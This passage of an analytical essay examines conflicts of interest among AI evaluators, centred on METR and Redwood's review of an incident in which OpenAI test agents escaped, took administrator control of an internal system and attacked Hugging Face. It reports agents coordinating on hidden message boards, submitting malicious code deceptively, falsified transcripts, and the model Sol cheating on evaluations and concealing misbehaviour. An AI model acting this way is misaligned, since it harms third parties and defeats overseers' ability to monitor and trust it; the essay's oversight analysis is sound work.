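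The extra data changed the findings. According to Jackson and Ford's Transformer article, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the team's understanding had "shifted greatly" on the last visit. The reviewers found the falsified transcripts on that visit, after an earlier search had missed them.

OpenAI deserves credit for going beyond what it had agreed to. METR says that OpenAI issued the final invitation to address limitations noted in the second draft. This suggests that a reviewer without legal powers can get more evidence if the company knows the report will list what it did not provide. But this works only if the reviewer can publish the list and the company cares how the list looks.

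### An analyst that had taken part

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been running on Sol, which would be a clear conflict of interest if Sol were a person.

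The reviewers were open about the risks, and Perrigo (2026) made their warning the subject of a TIME article, *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. Jackson and Ford report that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Some problems were plain errors. For example, one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time.

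Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent in the attack had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second analysis agent to take another look, it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved it. The reviewers therefore warned that their anecdotes might be too charitable to the agents. They also could not rule out deliberate deception by Sol, though they noticed none.

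A model from another company would not have taken part in the attack, but OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to let a competitor's system process transcripts it considered too sensitive to quote in full. With more time, people could have read a larger sample themselves. The reviewers believed that a reasonable human researcher would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

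The reviewers had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a model that has just attacked another company, but it limited the review. The reviewers could study what the model had done, but they could not test whether it would do the same thing under different conditions.

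### The footnote about METR's relations with companies

METR's disclosure that it depends on access, described at the start, is in the report's fifth footnote. The footnote is attached to the sentence about the edits the reviewers made after feedback from OpenAI.

METR admitted that its concern for relations with companies had affected its judgment calls. Conflict statements usually just list a reviewer's ties and leave readers to guess whether they made any difference. The admission also made the likely direction of the effect clear, because a reviewer who wants companies to keep cooperating would write more gently about OpenAI.

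METR did not say how large the effect was, how many passages it had changed for this reason, or how they were originally worded, and the earlier drafts are not public. Like the estimators in the coin-jar experiment, readers know which way to adjust but not by how much.

Readers can still decide where to adjust most for the investigators' tact. METR describes in detail the method behind the number of agents on the message board, which leaves little room for tact in that figure. The investigators' promise to stand by their "substantive claims and conclusions" does not cover emphasis and tone, which they had just said they changed. A careful reader should therefore rely more on the figures than on the adjectives, and should not judge a topic's importance by how much space it gets.

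The reviewers' praise of OpenAI deserves the most skepticism. They call OpenAI "very forthcoming" and the exercise an "excellent precedent". They may well be right, but reviewers hoping to be invited back would have written the same thing, so the praise is weak evidence of how well OpenAI cooperated. Their dated list of what they requested and received is much better evidence. It supports a more mixed verdict, because OpenAI first passed up the chance to supply broader data and then supplied most of it.

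Readers cannot use the footnote to detect omissions. The first-page statement about redactions covers only what OpenAI removed. If the reviewers left out a criticism so that companies would keep inviting outsiders, nothing in the text marks the omission. METR's candour also should not make readers trust it more, because disclosing a bias does not remove it. The experiments with bloggers showed that a disclosure can nevertheless make its author more persuasive.

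### Three accounts of the same attack

Another way to look for bias is to compare the review with accounts by people who had different ties:

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tie | Describing its own failure | Need future access to laboratories | Victim, but through flaws in its own systems |
| Outside help | CrowdStrike and other advisers | OpenAI's model | Forensic specialists |
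| Main period covered | May to July | July 7 to 13 | July 9 to 13 |
| Could not see or did not cover | Why staff let the tests continue | Training, safeguards and OpenAI's response | Decisions inside OpenAI |

OpenAI's own account contains the most damaging facts about OpenAI, because only OpenAI covered the period before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to an improvised message board and the test behind it, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage on July 4, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Axios reported these missed warnings under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

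The dates covered by the outside review would have allowed METR and Redwood to examine the June 27 alert and the July 7 restart. But the agreed questions excluded both events because those questions were about the agents, not the people in charge of them.

OpenAI said little about why its staff made these decisions. It wrote that the leaders who handled the July outage had not seen the significance of the message board, and that it was still reviewing how it had responded. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) complained of a lack of self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture, and found the outside report far more revealing. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post of the same day it admitted a mistake, writing that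 they "should have".

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped OpenAI validate its findings. Neither the blog post nor the introduction to the technical report specifies which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether it disputed any, so its involvement adds little to what readers can verify. The blog post does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, whose oversight OpenAI had promised in July.

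The reports' different loyalties show most clearly in how they treat agents that had ethical concerns. OpenAI quotes several that refused to join in or objected to particular tactics, and concludes that some ethical boundaries could survive even as the wider group behaved worse. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off soon joined it. It reported that some expressed ethical hesitation, "but this very rarely limited their behavior". It also searched for agents that thought of warning a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. These accounts can all be true, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's would think better of the agents than METR's figures justify, as one would expect when a company describes its own product.

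Other differences are harder to explain by anyone's interests. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the attack, and Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's account, reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. OpenAI also discusses that motive, so the accounts differ in emphasis, and neither is obviously more favorable to the company. The reviewers were better placed than Hugging Face to judge the agents' motives because they could search the agents' recorded reasoning, though mostly through Sol's summaries.

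The accounts also vary in how much credit they give OpenAI for discovering its own role. OpenAI's blog post says its investigation made the connection on July 20. The technical report adds that this happened after OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August, says more plainly that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then realised who had attacked it.

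Although Hugging Face was the victim, Adrien Carreira, who helped write its report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face had mixed interests, since the attack had also exposed weaknesses in its own systems. Its report is mainly a detailed record of events. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes several dated corrections to the published accounts and notes that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. By Dubach's count, the daily totals in Hugging Face's timeline add up to 17,613 actions.

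Agreement among the three accounts is weaker evidence than it seems. METR and Redwood took some of the technical details of the intrusion from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and OpenAI drew on METR and Redwood's work for its own report, so a mistake in one account could easily have passed into another. The reviewers did not try to confirm OpenAI's claims, including its estimate that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

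### The critics and their answers

Jackson and Ford objected that the company responsible for the incident "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They did not blame the investigators, whom they called some of the most respected people in their field. Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had allowed only six days on site, excluded the earlier break-outs and the aftermath, and withheld the main model. In a letter to Altman on September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit, allowed data from only one week and limited other access.

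The timeline partly answers this criticism. OpenAI tripled the number of days and eventually provided nearly all the transcripts that mattered for the agreed period. The remark about a single week describes the evidence well, although the formal period was longer. The claim that OpenAI dictated the terms is less accurate, because many of the questions came from METR's own list. But none of this answers Jackson and Ford's objection, because every improvement came at OpenAI's invitation. Cotra agreed with them on this point, writing that nobody should have to rely on companies to voluntarily bring in investigators or share data.

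METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. Within two weeks of publication, other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to Blumenthal. The agents had apparently used the site to communicate for weeks. METR and Redwood did mention in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers had told them of improvised message boards going back to at least May. A reviewer with more freedom might have followed that up before people outside OpenAI found the evidence.

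OpenAI also used the review in its dealings with politicians. In August, Representative Greg Casar asked the company to release its logs. OpenAI replied on August 31 by pointing to METR and Redwood's work and its own publications. Casar called the response insufficient because OpenAI still had not released the logs. The reviewers had not offered their report as a substitute for the logs, and could not have done so, because OpenAI's redaction right prevented them from publishing much of what they had read.

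Redwood and METR's dependence on access does not seem to have silenced them afterwards. Blumenthal mentions that researchers OpenAI had relied on for the investigation publicly warned about its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which launched on September 3. They feared that technical changes to the model could make abuse harder to detect and similar investigations harder to carry out. The report itself was also unflattering. This is some evidence that dependence on access had affected the wording more than the willingness to criticise. But it comes from people who had already had their access, and outsiders would not see any criticism they chose not to make.

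### The dismissal of METR's technical contact

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

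OpenAI said that all three fired researchers had mishandled sensitive information in breach of clear policies. In a statement quoted by Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It described a pattern of misconduct but did not make the details public.

The three replied on October 8 with a four-page letter and separate posts. Korbak said that OpenAI had told him in person, and never in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said that OpenAI gave a different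 reason for dismissing her, that she had opened an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting and that its IT staff had failed to withdraw the access when she asked.

All three also denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information, a technology news site. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

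NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to that fear by saying it remained committed to outside evaluators, whose access Altman had promised on September 12 to expand. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns.

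OpenAI's statements leave it unclear how much METR had to do with the dismissals. Forlini writes that the company did not link them to METR or to the incident. But NPR paraphrases OpenAI as saying that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. Outsiders cannot settle this from what either side has published. The former employees have a grievance and reputations to defend. OpenAI has an interest in appearing to welcome scrutiny and may have legal reasons for saying little about individuals.

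METR declined to comment to NPR. It received the communications that Korbak says he lost his job over, so it may be the only outside party that could say whether they looked improper. It may have declined because it owes OpenAI confidentiality or doesn't know enough to judge. But an organisation that needs OpenAI's goodwill would also have a reason to stay out of the dispute, even if it thought Korbak had done nothing wrong.

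The dismissals could make future reviews harder even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. METR and Redwood interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and relied on them to explain how the company had assembled the data. In describing its terms with OpenAI, METR mentions nothing like the NTSB's party agreement, which would have obliged the researchers to be open. OpenAI employees who deal with the next outside reviewer will have to decide for themselves how much to say, knowing that the company may later decide they said too much.

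## Ties between AI evaluators, their funders and the laboratories

Only three people investigated the Hugging Face attack, but their careers link two evaluators and one of the field's largest funders. Before joining METR, Ajeya Cotra did research at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood Research's chief scientist during the investigation, and METR now lists him among its technical staff. If Redwood reviews METR's work in future, Greenblatt's former colleagues will be judging the organization he now works with.

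### Moves between organisations

In September 2026, International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* reported that Joe Benton had left Anthropic and Josh Engels had left Google DeepMind to do independent safety research. Engels is now on METR's technical staff. Benton announced in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he would soon join METR too.

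It is hard to guess which way Benton would lean if he reviewed Anthropic. He has sympathy for the staff, and wrote that many safety researchers at AI companies want to do the right thing but feel trapped in a race. He also has a low opinion of the industry's caution, and thought Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. He knows how the safety team works. A one-year cooling-off period would keep him from reviewing Anthropic until the end of August 2027, and a three-year period like the one at NeurIPS until 2029. By then, much of what he knows about its systems will be out of date.

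Others have moved from funders to laboratories. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving the funder after almost seven years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and was an unpaid adviser to METR, an AI evaluator. He is no longer affiliated with METR, according to its *Holden Karnofsky* page. He joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay on the field's finances.

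Government institutes recruit from the same group. Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute. The British institute also supports METR financially, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice. A government that wanted to check METR's work might find that its own experts had worked with METR or that their institute had paid it.

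These moves have an innocent explanation, since the same skills are useful in all these jobs, but they create friendships that a list of past employers does not capture. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also disclosed that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it followed the rules for financial auditors.

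That may be too harsh on METR as a whole, because auditors' rules often allow a firm to keep a client if it takes the conflicted person off the job. METR could do the same if only a few of its staff had close friends at Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell from its disclosure how many do, or whether any of them evaluate Anthropic.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR got its first large-scale funding from the Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced the award, which also supported AI evaluations at RAND. METR now names more than a dozen other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and people from the trading firm Jane Street.

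METR has become stricter about money from laboratory staff. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, though not from senior decision-makers, and only if they made up less than half of its funding. METR now says it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. That clearly rules out a direct donation from an OpenAI engineer, but it is less clear what happens if the engineer gives to a pooled fund and the fund's managers choose METR. METR receives money from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy.

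Apollo Research charges for its work but refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This stops a laboratory from giving Apollo money beyond the fee, but the laboratory can still move its business to another evaluator.

Redwood Research relies on a few large grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Its income has since recovered. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. An organisation with such uneven income has good reason to care what its main funder thinks, even if the funder never comments on its research.

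Epoch AI, which measures what AI models can do, publishes the date and amount of every donation of at least $70,000. Its *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR names its donors on its website but doesn't give amounts there, so readers can judge Epoch AI's dependence on any one donor more easily than METR's.

| Organisation | Main funding | Financial link to a laboratory |
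|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations from foundations and individuals | Some donors' advisers and backers have invested in Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | Fees for its work | Laboratories can be paying clients |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving's main donors put money into Anthropic |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving, among others | The same |
| SaferAI | Jaan Tallinn, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* | Tallinn invested in Anthropic |

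### Good Ventures and the Anthropic shares

Coefficient Giving's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give largely through the foundation Good Ventures and invested early in Anthropic. In a widely shared accusation, Bass (2026) claimed that METR depends on more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares held by Good Ventures, and concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll."

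The investment is well documented. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that the couple moved their stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit in early 2025. Their spokesman said they did this to avoid profiting personally from selling it, but he declined to name the nonprofit. It could be Good Ventures, as Bass claims, but the couple have not confirmed this.

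Bass's argument is weakest when applied to METR. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, although it ends with "many others". *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is critical of the field's funders, says METR deliberately diversified away from them after its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. METR also says it has never accepted money from AI companies. Anthropic does not pay it, and there is no public evidence that METR would collapse if Anthropic's shares lost their value.

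METR does have an indirect link to a different Anthropic investor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations some of METR's donors follow.

The accusation fits Redwood and Epoch AI better, since both receive large grants from Coefficient Giving, but even for them the financial incentive is weak. A harsh report on Anthropic would reduce the funding of the organisation that wrote it only if the report lowered Anthropic's share price, the fall shrank the couple's giving, and the cut reached that organisation. Moskovitz has also said publicly that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", so he might welcome a harsh report. Grantees could be more influenced by what they believe he wants to hear than by the value of his shares.

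The shares would matter differently in a review of another laboratory. When Redwood's chief scientist helped to investigate OpenAI, Redwood's main funder had close links to Moskovitz, an investor in OpenAI's biggest rival. Moskovitz had also donated to OpenAI in its early years and later fallen out with its leaders. If these ties had any effect, they would presumably have made the review harsher, while METR's wish to keep its access would have made it gentler. Readers can't tell from the report whether either influence affected the review, or whether the two cancelled out.

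These links will probably grow. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives. Coefficient Giving told Transformer that it was "increasingly working with donors beyond Good Ventures" (Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). If many of the new donors work at Anthropic, Coefficient Giving will depend less on one early investor and more on people whose work its grantees may have to review. This could offset the independence that a funder would normally gain from having more donors.

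### Jaan Tallinn and SaferAI

SaferAI rates AI companies on how well they manage risk. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says that Tallinn is SaferAI's primary funder and also an observer on Anthropic's board. It also says that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on the rating method, and that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. Anthropic consistently ranks first among the 12 companies SaferAI rates. The essay quotes no reply from SaferAI or Tallinn.

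However, SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score. The essay reports three downgrades, but the three scores it lists (2.2, 1.9 and roughly 1.7 on a five-point scale) show only two. Even two downgrades count against the simplest version of the accusation, that SaferAI flatters Anthropic because SaferAI's funder invested in it.

A rater biased towards Anthropic could still lower its score when it weakened a policy, while keeping it above its competitors. To test for this bias, someone with no tie to Anthropic could apply SaferAI's published criteria to the same companies without knowing SaferAI's scores. If Anthropic came first again, critics would have less reason to suspect SaferAI's ranking. If it didn't, the two raters could compare their scores on each of the 65 criteria to find where they disagreed.

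Some of the essay's numbers are also unreliable. It says that Coefficient Giving has directed $336 million to AI safety since 2017, but later gives the same figure for its grants to all causes since 2011. The essay's claims about SaferAI may still be right, but a company under review would want better evidence before asking a rater to recuse itself.

### Depending on the laboratory for access

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that also read transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation, begins with a "note on independence". METR says it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any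 conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR also needed OpenAI's help to reach its conclusion. It tried to measure Sol's time horizon, meaning the length of task, by the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. Sol cheated so often that the answer depended on how METR counted the cheating:

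| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It based its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. Because its own measurements were so uncertain, METR had to give more weight to figures from the company it was evaluating.

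METR's assessment also involved discretion. METR noted that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but took some reassurance from how openly the model did this and from OpenAI's willingness to report it. METR argued, sensibly, that if OpenAI caught these problems, it would probably catch worse ones. It added that it might worry more about a model with fewer visible faults. Another reviewer could have put more emphasis on the concealment, given the same evidence.

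METR negotiated better terms for a wider study of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally in February and March 2026. None of the four had the right to approve the public report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot know whether another company took part and withdrew because it disliked METR's findings.

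METR wrote that its reliance on good relationships with companies had influenced this exit option and made METR slower to challenge redactions. It said it had also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful reviewer would leave out such a claim anyway, so the report would be biased only if METR kept flattering claims that were just as weak. Outsiders can't check that without the drafts.

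#### Working inside Anthropic

In October 2026, METR began an embedded assessment at Anthropic, in which its staff work inside the laboratory under agreed terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial conditions, but employees who work in Anthropic's offices and on its equipment seem likely to depend on it operationally.

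Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The second objection is more serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Even so, six people who see internal records every day may notice problems that visitors would miss, and Anthropic would find it embarrassing to expel them. It won't be clear how much that protects METR until it wants to publish something that Anthropic would prefer to keep quiet.

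This arrangement has already limited what a British parliamentary committee could see. METR had used internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had removed confidential details from the published report. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the company about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused to give the committee the full version. White said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

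Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research could be dangerous if the wrong people had it. But a committee of legislators now has to take METR's word for findings that it considers important. Checking them would require a second evaluator to whom Anthropic was willing to give access.

### How funders handle their own conflicts

Funders faced the problem of close ties within a small community before evaluators did. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to the organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. Staff who investigate grants must keep a list of relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, such as telling the people who approve the grant about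 the tie, bringing in an independent reviewer, or having the investigator step aside.

The choice between recusal and internal disclosure depends partly on "the availability of reasonable alternative reviewers". The same friendship could therefore lead to recusal in a field with many experts but only to internal disclosure in AI safety. This is practical, but it makes the safeguard weakest in the fields where close ties are most common.

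The organisation had a similar policy when it was called Open Philanthropy. Its lawyers listed each investigator's "material conflicts" and the steps the investigator had to take. The newer version drops that phrase and adds a warning against sitting on grantees' boards. Both versions cover the ties of individual staff, but not what to do when the organisation's main donors have a stake in a company that its grantees evaluate, the conflict critics complain about most.

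The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants in the same field, drafted a policy that relied more on public disclosure. Fund managers would have to recuse themselves if an applicant was a relative or current romantic partner. Living with an applicant or being a close friend would require disclosure but not recusal, and an ordinary friendship would require neither. The fund planned to publish some of these ties along with the grants.

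The manager who drafted it defended the small number of recusals by arguing that usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project to judge it, and they were the most likely to know the applicant. If they withdrew, the fund would probably reject good projects, and people would learn to avoid getting to know grantmakers. Critics replied that the conflicted manager could tell the other managers what they needed to know and let them vote. The drafter doubted that part-time managers would have time to pass on that much knowledge.

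The critics' suggestion resembles how the NTSB uses Boeing's engineers, who supply facts but take no part in the analysis. The NTSB has full-time staff to absorb what the engineers tell them. As the drafter feared, an incident review lasting a few weeks might well lack the time to do this unless its organisers planned for it.

The fund's argument is also less persuasive for incident reviews because an outstanding review can't make up for a bad one. A grantmaker looking for a few outstanding successes can accept some bad grants, so it makes sense to let an enthusiast with inside knowledge take a chance. An incident reviewer who is too generous may leave a dangerous practice in place. Reviews therefore justify more recusals than grants do, provided that enough reviewers remain.

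### How many reviewers remain

An invented example can show how quickly separate rules use up a small field. Suppose that 60 people are qualified to review an incident at a certain laboratory. One rule excludes the 40% who worked there recently, a second the 30% with a financial interest in it, and a third the 25% with close friends or relatives there. If having one of these ties makes a person no more or less likely to have another, the number left is:

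60 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 18.9

So about 19 people remain, although no single rule excludes even half of them. The result changes a great deal if the ties overlap. The three rules apply to 24, 18 and 15 people respectively, and some of these may be the same people:

| Overlap between the ties | People excluded | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Complete: the first rule already excludes everyone the others would | 24 | 36 |
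| Strong: the second rule excludes 6 more people and the third another 5 | 35 | 25 |
| What chance would produce | 41 | 19 |
| None: nobody has more than one tie | 57 | 3 |

The ties probably overlap, because someone who used to work at a laboratory is more likely to own its shares and have friends there. The true number would then be above 19, and dropping one rule might bring back fewer people than expected. If the overlap is strong, waiving the friendship rule at a laboratory's request would add only 5 reviewers, not 15.

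Reviews of incidents that involve several laboratories are much harder to staff. If the same rules apply to each laboratory separately, and ties to one are independent of ties to another, the share of people who remain eligible is 0.315 for one laboratory, 0.315² for two and 0.315³ for three. Out of 60 people, that leaves about 19, then 6, then 2. Overlap helps here too, since some people have ties to every laboratory and others to none. But researchers often move from one company to another, which gives them ties to both.

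A review of one laboratory can run into the same problem. If the organisers also exclude anyone with a tie to its main competitor, to guard against harshness, they are back to about six people. Those six could fill one team the size of METR and Redwood's and leave three people for a back-check, but only if all six were free at the same time.

Embedded assessments could further reduce the number of independent reviewers. METR lists 25 technical staff, and six of its employees now work at Anthropic. After an accident there, these six would be the outsiders who knew its systems best. But if they had missed the warning signs, they would be reviewing their own work.

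## Rules and proposals for choosing AI incident reviewers

After an accident, a laboratory will probably turn first to outsiders who already know its systems. Contracts for routine assessments determine who those outsiders are and what they can see and publish, so these contracts also affect incident reviews. OpenAI signed four of them in November 2026.

### OpenAI's contracts with its assessors

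OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. The pilot's protocols cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, disputes, conversations with employees and publication.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the work METR, Apollo and Goodfire will do. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo will test whether models could covertly work against their developers. Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a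 lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Conflict-of-interest rules about evaluators' job offers would not cover an offer to buy their whole company.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

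The terms are mostly better than the ones OpenAI disclosed a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outsiders who test models before release:

| | OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | Transluce's 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | OpenAI must approve it in writing | OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions |
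| Terms of the contract | Confidential | Transluce can describe them |
| Results on unreleased models | Confidential unless OpenAI agrees | Transluce cannot publish them |
| Payment | Offered to every assessor, whatever the results | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

The right to describe the contract may be the most useful change. Under the 2025 wording, an assessor who found the terms too restrictive could not have described them to readers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. METR had a similar right in the Hugging Face review, where OpenAI supplied far more transcripts after reading a draft that described the gaps.

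OpenAI's approval of staff is harder to defend. A laboratory has good reason to vet people who will see its unreleased models, but if it also screens them for conflicts of interest, it gets to decide which ties matter. It would presumably be quicker to object to a reviewer who holds a grudge or a rival's shares than to one who is friends with its staff. Transluce promises to report which requests for access OpenAI refused, but does not promise to report rejections of staff. It could publish how many proposed staff OpenAI rejected, and on which of the three grounds, without naming anyone.

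Two other terms would suit an incident review badly. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, but a lab's accidents may well involve unreleased models. And according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. That matters less for a study of how models behave, because Apollo can look at the training records. But the public still doesn't know why OpenAI's staff restarted their tests on July 7, days before the attack on Hugging Face, and much of the answer is presumably in their memories. A reviewer with Apollo's terms could report that OpenAI had declined to attest to an explanation, but perhaps not the explanation itself.

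The timing of publication raises a similar problem. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, give the company time to fix problems before the findings become public, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use. But if the finding is that managers ignored a warning, there is nothing to patch, and a delay would mostly give the company time to prepare its response.

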